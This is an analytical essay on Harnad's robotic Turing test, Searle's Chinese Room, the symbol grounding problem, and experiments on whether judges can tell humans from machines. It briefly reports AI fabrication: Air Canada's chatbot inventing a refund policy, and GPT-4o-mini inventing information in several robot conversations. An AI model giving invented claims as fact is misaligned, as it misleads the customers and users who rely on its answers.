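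Searle also argued that Harnad could not fall back on the systems reply. If the man cannot get from the shapes of symbols to their meanings, neither can the room as a whole, and "what goes for the room goes for the robot". This begs the question against Harnad, who thinks the robot has something extra, a causal connection between its symbols and the objects they refer to. But Searle is entitled to ask why that connection should produce understanding.

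In another reply titled *Harnad responds*, Harnad answered Searle that much of the nervous system is devoted to sensing, movement and internal copies of the patterns that the senses receive. A robot can't pass his test without sensors, so he had a reason apart from the Chinese Room to include them. He added that Searle's argument shows only that thinking can't all be computation, so some of it could still be.

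In his reply to Hayes, he went further, saying that a computer connected to a camera is still not a camera, whereas people to a great extent *are* their sensory and motor transducers and the extensions of these in the brain. If these parts stopped working, he argued, there would be no thinking. In 1991 he had warned against treating sensors as simple devices, like the light detectors that open a bank's doors, added to a computer that does the real mental work.

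The evidence from the nervous system shows that perceiving and moving are big jobs for a brain, but it doesn't show that thinking consists in them, which Harnad presented as a hypothesis.

Dyer argued that a machine could do without real sensors. His program would live in a simulated room with a chair and receive exactly the signals that real sensors would have sent. When it "moved", the simulation would compute what it should see next. Harnad replied that a simulated environment can provide only simulated contact with things, just as a simulated aeroplane provides only simulated flight.

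The aeroplane comparison isn't decisive, because some simulations do the thing they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. Dyer thought that thinking is processing information, and so is more like adding than flying. Harnad thought the Chinese Room had already refuted that view, so his answer to Dyer works only if Searle's argument is sound.

Dyer also objected that computers themselves consist of transducers, since every circuit converts energy from one form to another. Harnad agreed but thought this was irrelevant. Every program has to run on something physical, he argued, but only transducers that face the outside world can connect it to objects such as teacups.

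Bringsjord (1993) denied, in the subtitle of *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems*, that any sensorimotor capacity is necessary. Harnad answered that being able to imagine thought without transducers doesn't make it physically possible. That is fair, but Hauser had made a similar complaint about the Chinese Room. No real person could carry out such a program by hand fast enough to hold a conversation, so the story shows at most that a mindless candidate could conceivably pass the verbal test. This refutes the claim that understanding just means passing the test, but not Hauser's view that passing is strong but fallible evidence of understanding.

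### A camera, a neural network and a motor

None of these writers had today's robots in front of them. Take one that uses a neural network, a program that turns one set of numbers into another by multiplying and adding, using "weights" that training has adjusted. The robot reaches for a cup in five steps:

| Step | What happens | Could Searle do it by following rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light falls on a grid of tiny cells and produces electric charge | No |
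| Converter | A circuit measures the charge and assigns numbers to it | No, he would need an instrument |
| Neural network | A chip multiplies and adds the numbers | Yes |
| Command | The chip produces new numbers, such as the angle for each joint | Yes |
| Motors | Electric current turns the joints | No |

Searle can take over everything between the converter and the motors, even if the program is called a neural network. He argued in 1993 that if we identify a network purely by its calculations, any general-purpose computer can do them, so the Chinese Room argument still applies. It would be different if we identified the network by physical features such as its voltages, but he said we would then be speculating about biology and no longer talking about computation.

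Searle would be far too slow to control the robot. A small colour picture, 224 by 224 pixels, contains 150,528 numbers. If the network has a billion weights and uses each of them once, a single command takes a billion multiplications. At one per second, without sleep, Searle would need nearly 32 years to move the robot's arm. In the verbal test such a delay only makes the replies late, but a robot that has to catch a falling cup must move before the cup lands. Searle can therefore preserve the robot's performance only if we also imagine him to be impossibly fast.

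The man in the room might fail to understand because he works so slowly. The philosopher Paul Churchland compared Searle to a man who waves a magnet and sees no light, which doesn't refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Harnad replied that the magnet does produce a kind of light, which oscillates too slowly for our eyes to detect, and that he knew of no reason to expect symbol manipulation to become thought above a certain speed. I know of none either, but a robot does need speed to pass the test, so a man with a pencil is a poorer substitute for a robot's computer than for a pen-pal's.

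If Searle could work fast enough, he could carry out the steps the robot uses to distinguish the cup from the kettle and work out how to reach it. Only the camera, the converter and the motors would remain. Engineers could replace the camera with another that produced the same numbers, or feed the network a recording, without changing its calculations. This robot's sensors are uncomfortably similar to the bank-door detectors that Harnad warned about.

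Harnad didn't expect such a robot to pass. In 1990 he thought a successful one would more likely do most of its work without symbols, and his argument is more persuasive for that kind of machine. If sensors and analogue circuits did much of the recognising, Searle could take over far less of the work. But Harnad also held that a program by itself would be mindless "either way". If a robot of the present design did pass, his argument would still exempt it from Searle's, but only because it has a camera and motors.

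Dyer's simulated room sharpens the difficulty. Programs already do household chores in simulated homes, and engineers could connect one to a real robot. If the robot's camera sent the same numbers as the simulation, the program would do the same calculations. Would connecting it to the robot make it begin to understand the word "cup"?

A robot could escape the argument if understanding is partly an ability to deal with objects such as cups. A program may gain that ability when it is put in a robot, just as an engine can take you somewhere only once it is in a car. But Harnad thinks that understanding includes a feeling, and it is hard to see why a program would start to feel something because its numbers now come from sensors. In 2011 he said that we would never be able to explain how and why anything that passes the robotic test feels, if it does.

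Harnad has been cautious about such machines. In *Vector Grounding?*, he considers a large language model that is also an independent robot and can learn to recognise and handle the things that a basic set of its words refer to. He writes that it "would have a shot at" having its words mean something to it.

### What escaping the argument proves

If Harnad is right, a robot that passes his test is not merely a program, and Searle can't impersonate it and report from the inside that it has no mind. The first claim is nearly true by definition, because a program alone can't pick up a cup. The second is more interesting, but it doesn't show that the robot has a mind. Harnad accepts this, because he thinks no Turing test can guarantee a mind.

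A robot's protection from the Chinese Room argument also comes from how it works, whichever test it takes. A robot that sits in an office and writes letters, drawing on what it has seen and touched, is taking only the verbal test, yet Searle can't become this robot any more than he can become one that lays the table. Harnad points out that a candidate for the verbal test doesn't have to be a pure program. A judge who worried about the Chinese Room could therefore keep the verbal test and ask to inspect the machine.

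The robotic test has the advantage of excluding bodiless programs without anyone having to inspect them. But it does not exclude a program with a camera and a pair of arms, and Searle thought such a robot understood no more than the program did alone. To answer him, Harnad has to explain what dealing with real cups contributes to the meaning of the word "cup".

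## How acting in the world limits what symbols can be taken to mean

Harnad argued that anyone who watches a robot interact with real cups can check what its word "cup" means against what it does with them, not just against more words. He thought people badly needed this check because, once they have decided what a machine's symbols mean, almost everything the machine produces seems to confirm their interpretation.

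### The hall of mirrors

Harnad described people in this condition as lost in a "hermeneutic hall of mirrors" (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation). His examples of things people read too much into include dreams and tea leaves. A fortune-teller might see a journey in the leaves, then point to another clump that looks to her like a ship as evidence. The ship seems to confirm the journey, but both are her own interpretations of the leaves.

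With a machine that uses symbols, the illusion can last much longer. The fortune-teller eventually finds a clump that doesn't fit her story, but a symbol system, such as arithmetic or a programming language, is by definition one that people can interpret consistently throughout. A machine also passes the verbal test only if its replies keep making sense as English, so a judge who reads them as English never finds one that doesn't fit. Harnad concluded that a consistent interpretation may still be wrong. For example, engineers can consistently read the numbers in a flight simulation as height, speed and fuel, even though no aircraft is flying.

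Dyer defended machine understanding with an arithmetic program called COUNT, and he described some of its parts as "knowledge", "concepts" and "episodic memory". Harnad replied that these descriptions came from the interpreter, just like the claim that the program understood arithmetic, so they couldn't be evidence for that claim.

### What people saw in Nim's hands

Harnad's real-life example is research from the 1960s and 1970s in which several teams taught apes to communicate with hand signs or artificial symbols. Some teams reported that the apes had begun to form sentences. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) examined this claim in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* with a chimpanzee called Nim. People who used American Sign Language raised Nim from the age of two weeks, and he learned 125 signs. Over about a year and a half, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of two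 or more signs.

At first the combinations looked grammatical. When Nim combined "more" with one other sign, he put "more" first 974 times and second 124 times. He put verbs such as "tickle" before "me" or "Nim" five times as often as after. The researchers calculated that a simple habit of putting some kinds of sign first and others last couldn't explain his two-sign combinations.

Nim's longer combinations were less impressive. A child who says "sit chair" soon says "sit daddy chair", which adds information, but Nim went from "play me" to "play me Nim", which adds none. His longest combination, apparently a request for an orange, had sixteen signs but only five different ones.

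Then the researchers studied three and a half hours of video. Nim's signing came directly after a teacher's 87 per cent of the time. About a third of what he signed only repeated some or all of what the teacher had just signed, compared with 18 per cent of what children at a similar stage said. Children built on an adult's words in 21 per cent of their utterances, and Nim in 7 per cent. He also interrupted constantly, which children learning to talk or sign hardly ever do.

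Neither Nim's teachers nor the many visiting experts fluent in sign language had noticed how much he depended on his teachers. In Scientific American's *Project Nim*, Terrace recalls watching one video at least a dozen times before he saw that the teachers were making Nim's signs a quarter of a second before Nim did. Until then he had always watched Nim's hands.

Terrace and colleagues found similar prompting in films of other apes, and doubted some famous anecdotes. When someone pointed out a swan and asked the chimpanzee Washoe what it was, she signed "water bird". She may have been naming the water and then the bird, rather than inventing a name for the swan as admirers thought. Another chimpanzee, Lana, learned to produce a string of symbols that her trainers translated as "please machine give apple". The researchers pointed out that pigeons can learn to peck four colours in a fixed order,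 and asked what anyone would gain by translating green, white, red, blue as "machine give R42 grain".

Nim is an awkward example for Harnad because he had a body and lived among bananas and oranges, yet people still misread him. When he signed "Nim banana" as a teacher held one out, he could have meant that he eats bananas, that this one was for him, or that it belonged to him. The teacher would have handed it over in any case, so Terrace and colleagues had no clear basis for choosing between these meanings. A body helps an interpreter only if somebody arranges a situation in which different meanings would lead to different actions.

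Nim would also have failed Harnad's test almost immediately, so the study is good evidence of how people fool themselves but weaker evidence that a robotic test would stop them. A video recording exposed the mistake, and a recording would work just as well for a typed conversation. In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace later concluded that chimpanzees can't even learn words, because they sign to get rewards and not to name things. If he is right, people also misread Nim's single signs.

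### A dictionary with no way out

Collecting more symbols doesn't help an interpreter who has no independent way to find out what any of them mean. Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. You look up "ban-ma" and find the characters for "striped horse", which you can't read either. You look those up and find more characters, and eventually you reach ones you have already looked up.

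A Chinese reader can use a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary because she already knows what many of the words mean. If her mind were only another set of symbols, someone else would have to interpret them, and that person's mind would need an interpreter too, without end. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. Solving it requires connecting symbols to what they stand for without relying on an interpreter.

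Code-breakers can read a secret message without a key because only one way of turning its letters into English gives sensible sentences. One could object, then, that patterns among symbols carry more information than the preceding argument suggests. But a code-breaker already knows English and what English speakers are likely to write about. She uses the patterns to work out which familiar words the message contains, and her knowledge of the world to understand them.

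Harnad's solution is to start with words that the system learns directly from things, as he thinks children do. A robot could sort images from its camera until it found the features that distinguish horses, and attach the word "horse" to whatever has them. If it did the same for stripes, it could then learn what "ban-ma" means from the dictionary and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

Harnad tested the sorting step with neural networks that learned to classify twelve lines as short, medium or long. Compared with networks that had only learned to copy the lines, their internal responses were more alike for lines in the same class and less alike for lines in different classes. People who learned to sort unfamiliar textures also came to see those in the same class as more alike and those in different classes as less alike. This suggests that learning to name things changes how a system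 perceives them. However, sorting twelve lines is much simpler than recognising a horse, and Harnad called this kind of model a toy.

Harnad (1986) presented his robotic test to an online newsgroup in *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories*, and a reader named Drew Lawson objected that objects are symbols too. On Lawson's view, someone who sees a car coming and jumps aside has responded to a symbol, much as a program responds to a word. Harnad answered such objections by arguing that a symbol's shape is arbitrary. People could have used any other sound for "car", but the image of a car grows as the car approaches, whatever people call it.

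### Four objects and twenty-four translations

A small example shows why conversation alone can't settle what a machine's words refer to. A china cup, a metal spoon, an apple and a metal key are arranged clockwise in a circle, in that order. A machine uses the names Tam, Bok, Rin and Sul, and one other word, "zels". You translate the names as the cup, the spoon, the apple and the key, and "zels" as "is metal". Under this translation, everything the machine tells you is true.

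If we move each name one place clockwise, Tam is the spoon, Bok the apple, Rin the key and Sul the cup. To match, we translate "zels" as "comes just after something metal".

| Sentence | First translation | Second translation | True or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam zels | The cup is metal | The spoon comes just after something metal | False on both |
| Bok zels | The spoon is metal | The apple comes just after something metal | True on both |
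| Rin zels | The apple is metal | The key comes just after something metal | False on both |
| Sul zels | The key is metal | The cup comes just after something metal | True on both |

The trick works for any sentence. Write π for the rule that replaces each object with its neighbour. On the first translation, "Tam zels" is true if the object named Tam belongs to the set of things that zel. On the second, π has replaced both the object and every member of the set:

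Tam's object is in the set, if and only if π(Tam's object) is in π(the set)

Because π never maps two objects to the same object, the two sides always agree. The same holds for words that relate two objects, such as "is heavier than", and for longer sentences built with "not", "and" or "every". There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four names to four objects, and each has a matching translation of the other words. Talking to the machine, for however long, cannot rule out any of them.

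Suppose instead that the machine is a robot. You ask it to fetch Tam, and it correctly brings you the cup. Only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning the names make Tam the cup. If it then correctly brings the spoon when you ask for Bok, 2 are left. If it also correctly brings the apple for Rin, only one is left, and Sul has to be the key.

This assumes the robot uses its words consistently. A robot that picked at random from the remaining objects each time would also get all three right once in 24 attempts, so a careful judge would repeat the test.

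It also assumes that you know what "fetch" means. Someone defending the second translation could say that Tam is the spoon and that "fetch" means "bring whatever stands just before". You can test this by swapping the spoon and the key. The object before the spoon is now the apple, but the robot still brings the cup. The defender would have to replace "just before" with an arbitrary list that pairs the spoon with the cup, the apple with the spoon, and so on. They would have to do the same for "wash", "lift" and "point to".

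Such a list is logically possible, but there is a better reason to reject it than its clumsiness. The robot can't fetch Tam if you hide the cup, but it can if you hide the spoon. Its use of the name therefore depends on the cup, which is the causal connection Harnad demands. He insists that an interpreter can't create this connection by matching words to objects in a table, because the robot itself has to pick out the cup using what its sensors receive from it.

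### The rabbit and its parts

Fetching an object does not fully settle what a word means. The American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears somebody say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might mean undetached rabbit parts, such as a leg still on the rabbit, which are present whenever a rabbit is. If the linguist asks for a gavagai and gets a rabbit, he also gets a complete set of undetached rabbit parts.

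The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the answer is yes, the word seems to stand for the whole animal. But the phrase he takes to mean "the same as" might mean "part of the same rabbit as", in which case the answer would also be yes. Quine thought no amount of behavioural evidence would remove this kind of doubt.

This doubt applies no more to a robot than to a person, so it is hardly a reason to reject a robotic test that people would face on the same terms. It is also much narrower than the doubt about Tam. In the verbal test, a judge couldn't tell whether the word meant the cup or the key. Once she has seen the robot fetch the cup, she may still wonder whether the word means the cup or all the parts of the cup, but the robot brings her the same object either way.

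### What the judge at the screen can't see

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Turing's Test" (1990), an essay collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), that Turing's judge lacks the evidence needed to find out what a machine means. He simplified the test by leaving out the human player, so the judge questions one candidate and has to decide whether it is thinking.

In ordinary life we can usually tell that someone thinks before we know any of their thoughts, for example by seeing that they are a person. Turing's screen prevents this, so the judge can detect thinking only by detecting a particular thought, which requires knowing what the candidate means by some sentence.

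Suppose a machine's replies are grammatical and well informed. Davidson agreed that this can't be an accident and that thought must lie behind it, but the thought may be a programmer's. She may have known how English words connect to things and given the machine only the connections between words. The words on the screen would then have a meaning, though the machine would mean nothing by them.

We normally learn what people mean in one of two ways. If we know that we are dealing with a person, we can assume that she learned her words as others do, in the presence of the things they stand for. Otherwise we have to watch how she, her listeners and the objects around them affect one another. A judge at a screen can neither make that assumption nor watch those interactions. Davidson objected that Turing's test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not that it judges a machine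 from the outside. He also did not care what the candidate was made of. He wrote that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of but still consider his friend a person.

Davidson thought the easiest remedy was to let the judge watch the candidate interact with the world. This demand is weaker than Harnad's, because a machine with a camera and a pointer could show which things its words refer to even if it couldn't tie a shoelace. It is stronger in another way, because Davidson thought, according to Marcia Cavell's introduction to the collection, that a speaker's words have meaning only if the speaker has a history of dealing with other people and with things. A newly built robot with another robot's memory might fetch a cup perfectly and still lack that history.

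A speaker's history of causal connections with an object may explain all or only part of what a word for it means. *Davidson on Turing* (2005) considers John and his double, who each know a different man. It credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with showing that John's thoughts are about his own acquaintance, Bob, at least partly because of a causal connection between the two men. It attributes to Davidson and the philosopher Jerry Fodor the bolder view that a concept of an object consists in such connections. If the connections are only part of the meaning, a judge who has seen which object a word is connected to has learned only part of what the speaker means by it.

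### Fewer explanations that fit

Having to fetch objects narrows down what a robot's words can refer to. Harnad wanted to test every human ability at once because this would also narrow down how the robot works, since fewer designs can produce all of human performance than part of it. He called this the convergence argument. A rule that matches questions to stored answers may explain how a program replies to "Where is the cup?", but it won't explain how a robot notices that somebody has moved the cup, reaches round the teapot for it and mentions that it is chipped.

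Harnad associated overinterpretation with small, unfinished models. If you say a chess program "wants" to bring out its queen, you stop noticing how many different programs would have made the same move. He advised researchers not to describe their models in mental terms until the models could do everything people do.

The argument gives a good reason to test for more abilities, and more kinds of ability, but it doesn't guarantee that the tests will leave only one explanation. Harnad imagined an aeroplane that flies using internal magnets and can do everything an ordinary airliner can. Passengers would notice no difference, but anyone who assumed it flew in the usual way would be wrong. He accepted that several designs might likewise pass the robotic test, just as several theories might fit everything physicists could ever observe. Choosing the wrong theory in physics would harm nobody, but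 he wrote that the choice could matter to the candidate when minds are involved, because a candidate that had experiences would know it had them.

### Reference without meeting the thing

Many of our words refer to things we have never perceived and couldn't pick out. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because other English speakers could tell the difference and he was using their word. If you sent him to fetch an elm branch, he might come back with beech, and a judge who relied on that test would wrongly conclude that his word didn't refer to elms.

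Some philosophers think the same applies to language models. Reto Gubelmann argues that models follow a community's rules for using words, partly because companies train them on human feedback, and that this is enough to give their words meaning. If he is right, a chatbot's "elm" refers to elms in the same way Putnam's did.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reply that people use these models in their linguistic practices, but the models don't take part in them. Somebody who makes a claim can give reasons for it and is responsible if it is false. Training adjusts a model's parameters when its output gets a low score, but the model can't consider whether the score was fair. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to pay.

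That case shows who was responsible for the chatbot's claim, but not that its word "refund" failed to refer to refunds. The customer and the court both understood the word to mean refunds. Small children can't be held to account for what they say either, yet they can refer to a dog. Even so, Putnam's example is harder to extend to a machine than Gubelmann suggests. Putnam couldn't recognise elms, but he had seen trees, whereas a language model relies on people for the reference of every word it uses.

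Floridi and colleagues' main claim is that language models do not solve the grounding problem but get round it. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person consults reliable sources and draws conclusions from them. A model turns the question into coded pieces of text and calculates an output, which a human reader then interprets. If h is the situation of the person asking, the model succeeds when

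P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The left side is the set of claims a reader finds in the model's output. The right side is the set of claims a well-informed person could draw from the sources. The symbol ⊆ means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. An invented refund policy violates this condition even if the chatbot also gives the real one.

Floridi and colleagues give the person's route one connection that the model's lacks, from the person to the world through experience. On this account, a model can write that snow is white because people who had seen snow wrote so first. Harnad now explains the success of language models in much the same way. But the mathematics does not prove that models lack access to the world, because Floridi and colleagues leave that connection out when they set up the comparison. That conclusion depends on their reasons for leaving it out.

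Those reasons are good for a model trained only on text but weaker for a robot. Floridi and colleagues say that robots, too, only process representations, in their case digital data from sensors. But a robot's camera can record a cup that nobody has described or photographed, so that image doesn't come from a human author. The human brain also receives only signals from the eyes. To distinguish people from robots, Floridi and colleagues therefore have to rely on the difference between processing signals and having an experience. They acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether a sufficiently sophisticated connection to the world could count as grounding.

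### A link inside the machine

Another way to avoid reading too much into a machine's words is to look inside it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, first released in October 2025, began with transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. The researchers gave every word two unrelated codes, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. The codes therefore gave a model no sign that the "book" in the scene was related to the "book" that somebody mentioned.

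They trained small models from scratch to predict the next word and then tested them on 100 common nouns. For example, the notes might record that a child asked for a new book, and the model had to complete the child's remark "I love this". The researchers compared the result with what happened when they put a different noun, such as "toy", into the notes. Their measure was

surprisal = −log P(word, given what came before)

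Surprisal is 0 if the model gives the word a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability falls. If "book" has a lower surprisal when there is a book in the scene, the model has learned to connect the word with the object.

Transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, learned to do this, as did the newer Mamba-2, but the older LSTM hardly did. Early in training, the connection was strongest for words that often appeared in both the notes and the speech, but this overlap explained less and less of the connection as training went on.

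Wu and colleagues then traced the connection to about seven "attention heads" in a twelve-layer transformer, components that carry information from one position to another. These heads linked the word in the scene to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching them off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, whereas switching off the same number of other heads at random barely changed it, to 4.76. They found similar components when they replaced the notes with photographs, although showing the models the right object improved their predictions somewhat less.

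This partly answers Harnad's complaint about labels. The researchers call what these components do "grounding", much as Dyer called part of his program "knowledge". But the name "grounding" implied that switching these components off would damage the model's predictions more than switching off others, and the experiment could have shown otherwise.

It is less clear whether the experiment shows grounding in Harnad's sense. In the first version the "scene" was also text, so the model had only learned to connect symbols with other symbols, and Wu and colleagues say theXperiment can be seen this way. The photographs are better evidence, because the program that processed them had learned from images alone. Floridi and colleagues object that a photograph is another human-made representation. That leaves a gap between the photograph and the thing itself, which a robot's own camera could fill.

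### Files instead of cups

Even if words need a connection to something outside language, the speaker may not need a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding as a consistent, causal connection between symbols and things that exist independently of those symbols. They argue that an intelligent agent needs grounding to have goals, understand causes and learn from experience, but that a digital environment can provide it.

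In one thought experiment, a language model runs on a server and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It can write and sell software, keep notes in files and see which of its products earn the most. If it tries something that doesn't work, it gets a result from the environment that it didn't choose.

The test with four objects also works with computer files. If a judge gives the agent four files and it correctly opens three of them by name, the judge will know which name belongs to which file. Harnad's objection that a simulated environment can provide only simulated grounding doesn't apply, because these are real files. For words such as "file", "password" and "web page", a judge can watch the agent deal with the things themselves without giving it a physical body.

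Ma and Narayanan's agent can't do the same for "cup". It could order a cup online, but it would be choosing from descriptions and pictures that people had made. It can also ask a cooperative human to do things it can't do itself, so for some purposes it can act through another person's body. This doesn't undermine their argument that an agent needs no feel for the physical world to be intelligent. They treat consciousness as a feature of human intelligence in particular. But their agent could be intelligent without having the connection to cups that Harnad requires.

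### Whether the word means anything to the robot

In a footnote to his 1991 paper, Harnad rejected the distinction philosophers often draw between whether a creature has experiences and whether its thoughts are about anything. He wrote that if it were not like anything to be in a state that is about something, the difference between real and "as-if" aboutness "would vanish completely". A robot without experience would then be like a book, which is about whales only because readers take it to be.

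This concession weakens his claim that the robotic test can "immunize" us against overinterpretation. A judge who watches the robot fetch can rule out that "Tam" means the spoon. But she can't tell whether the robot experiences anything, so if Harnad's footnote is right, she can't tell whether "Tam" really refers to the cup or only seems to.

The footnote probably goes too far. An unfeeling robot that finds the cup wherever you put it still differs from a dictionary that defines "cup", and Harnad's theory of grounding depends on that difference. He wrote in 1990 that grounding might not be enough for mental states but would at least get us out of the circle in which one interpretation supports another. He would be more consistent if he said that the robot's word is connected to the cup whether or not the robot feels anything, and that feelings determine only whether the word means something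 to the robot.

On that view, Harnad's test protects well against mistakes about what a machine's words refer to, at least for things the machine can handle. It does not give the same protection against wrongly crediting a machine with understanding, unless understanding consists in dealing properly with things. Harnad has to accept this because he counts a feeling as part of understanding.

Watching a robot at work may even make a judge more willing to believe that it understands. Nim's teachers could see that he took the banana and ate it, but they overestimated how much else he was doing when he signed for it. A judge could make the same mistake after a robot hands them the right cup.

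## Whether judges are misled less by robots than by text

Harnad's claim that his test protects against overinterpretation is partly a prediction about judges. If he is right, people should make fewer mistakes about a machine they can watch at work than about one that only sends them text.

Judges can mistake a machine for a human, or they can know it is a machine and credit it with a mind it lacks. Experimenters can count how often people make the first mistake, but not the second. They can only measure how much of a mind people attribute to a machine, and whether that changes when the machine gets a voice or a body.

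### The ELIZA effect

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. The program looked for keywords, changed "my" to "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If someone typed that her mother made her unhappy, it might ask her to say more about her family, though it had no information about what mothers are.

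Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The term "ELIZA effect" now refers to the tendency to read understanding into a computer's simple responses.

The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, so she did not mistake it for a person. She may not have thought it had a mind either, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Jones and Bergen's judges seldom picked ELIZA as the human, so people can confide in a program even if it is bad at passing for human.

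### A robot with a hidden operator

In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) gave a verbal Turing test through a robot. At a robotics institute in Barcelona, 34 people met IVO, a two-armed robot that can move about a room and pick things up. The language model GPT-4o-mini generated the robot's replies for 17 of them, and a hidden person typed the replies for the other 17. The participants knew they were taking part in a Turing test and that either a person or a language model might be replying.

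Each participant did two tasks. In one, they questioned the robot as if it were the concierge of a university building. In the other, they had a small package and could decide whether to hand it over. They did each task once with a robot that only stretched out its arm and once with a robot that came up to them and followed their head movements.

Both operators had the same synthetic voice. A delay of one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character slowed the model to the speed of a human typist, adding about 13 seconds to a 40-character reply. The same software moved the robot in both cases, and the operators only decided when to start an action.

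After each of the four encounters, participants said whether the operator was an AI or a human, which produced 136 judgments:

| Operator | Judged AI | Judged human | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 15 | 78% |
| Hidden person | 50 | 18 | 26% |
| Both | 103 | 33 | 52% |

The participants were right 71 times out of 136. Hriscu and colleagues report p = 0.334, which means that people guessing at random would do at least this well about a third of the time.

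The participants answered "AI" in 76 per cent of all cases, not in about half, as they would have by tossing a coin. They gave that answer 78 per cent of the time about the model and 74 per cent of the time about the hidden person, so they recognised the model mainly because they said "AI" so often. Only the difference of about four percentage points could reflect an ability to tell the two apart.

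The human operators' instructions probably contributed to this lean. In the concierge task they had to answer strictly from a document, and their language was even more formal than the model's. Slow replies mattered too. Participants cited slowness 70 times when they answered "AI" and 20 times when they answered "human". A thirteen-second wait is ordinary for a typed message but odd face to face, so a delay meant to make the model seem human may have made both operators seem mechanical.

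Hriscu and colleagues also suggest that participants could identify the model more easily when it invented information. It did this in eight conversations, and participants identified it correctly in six. But that rate, 75 per cent, is slightly below their success rate with the model overall, so these few cases are no evidence that the inventions helped them.

The 136 judgments are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each person met the same operator type all four times. Somebody who decided during the first conversation that the robot was an AI, and stuck to it, would be right four times or wrong four times. Statisticians correct for such repetition by calculating an effective number of judgments:

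effective number = 136 ÷ (1 + 3ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely one person's results resemble each other. If they are unrelated, ρ is 0 and all 136 judgments count, but if they are always the same, ρ is 1 and the judgments count as only 34. In that case the usual margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 17, so the participants' true accuracy could be anywhere from 35 to 69 per cent. The lean towards "AI" is still convincing with 34 judgments, but the finding that people could not tell the operators apart is much less secure.

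Judges were no more accurate when the robot moved than when it stood still. The same software moved it for both operators, so its movements could hardly have revealed which one was using it. The experiment therefore shows how people judge words that reach them through a robot, not how they would judge a machine that had to control its own body.

### When people expect a program

The participants in Barcelona knew that a person might be in control, but Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025), in *React to This (RTT)*, told 20 people that nobody was controlling the characters they were about to meet. In fact, a human operator controlled every character.

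Six characters appeared one at a time on a large television screen: a human, a robot, a penguin, a fish, a banana and a toilet. Cameras tracked the operator's face and upper body, and the character copied the movements. The participants also heard that the characters could not process sound or understand language. They had one minute with each character to find out what it could do physically, emotionally and socially. They waved, pulled faces, threw punches, tried to peel the banana and complimented the penguin on its scarf.

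In interviews afterwards, eight of the 20 participants suspected that a person controlled at least one character, and nine thought that all six were autonomous. One participant would not give a clear answer, and the researchers lost another's answer because of a damaged video. The published figures do not account for the remaining participant.

Appearance seems to have influenced these suspicions, although every character had an operator. Four people suspected the human character, two suspected the penguin and the fish, and nobody suspected the banana or the toilet. Some participants took quick reactions as a sign of a person, while one thought they made a program more likely.

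Zhang, Etesam and Lim propose that an autonomous character should pass their test if most people think a human is operating it. Their human operators failed by that standard. But the participants had good reason to believe the researchers' false description, so the result mainly shows how hard it is for a minute of lifelike movement to overcome what people have been told. The study also had no autonomous characters for comparison, so it can't show how often people would suspect that a human was operating one.

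### Timing and movement

People can sometimes detect a human from much less than a conversation. In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022), participants played a button-pressing game next to iCub, a humanoid robot. The player and the robot each responded to a different colour of shape on a screen. In some rounds, another participant in a separate room controlled iCub's button presses. In other rounds, a program controlled them, with reaction times that varied within the human range but not in quite the human pattern.

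Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the "Turing test" fools human subjects* that participants guessed after 100 trials whether a program or a person was in control. They were right 50 per cent of the time when it was the program and more often when it was a person. The researchers concluded that people were sensitive to human timing but that the program had passed.

As in Barcelona, success with one kind of operator can be misleading on its own, because people who tended to answer "human" would also recognise a human operator more than half the time. Wells's figures suggest that participants could tell the operators apart to some extent, since they must have said "human" more often when a person was in control than when the program was. But Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports that they were wrong about the program more than half the time.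 If so, a general tendency to answer "human" could explain much more of the result.

Judges did better when they could watch a partner's whole movement instead of waiting for a button press. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* reports a mirror game in virtual reality, in which two players match each other's movements. Participants identified their partner correctly about 74 per cent of the time. They took the artificial partner for a human in 26.9 per cent of trials and a human partner for an artificial one in 25.8 per cent, which shows almost no bias either way.

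Judges mistook the artificial partner for a human most often in short trials, but they mistook the human for a machine more often in long trials (28.3 per cent) than in short ones (16.7 per cent). Watching for longer may have made them more suspicious in general.

These results can be compared with those of Jones and Bergen's typed test, in which judges talked to one partner at a time. Zhang, Etesam and Lim cite that test's results in their introduction.

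| Experiment | Machine judged human | Person judged human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed conversation with GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 13 points |
| Conversation through a robot with GPT-4o-mini | 22% | 26% | 4 points |
| Mirror game in virtual reality | 27% | 74% | 47 points |

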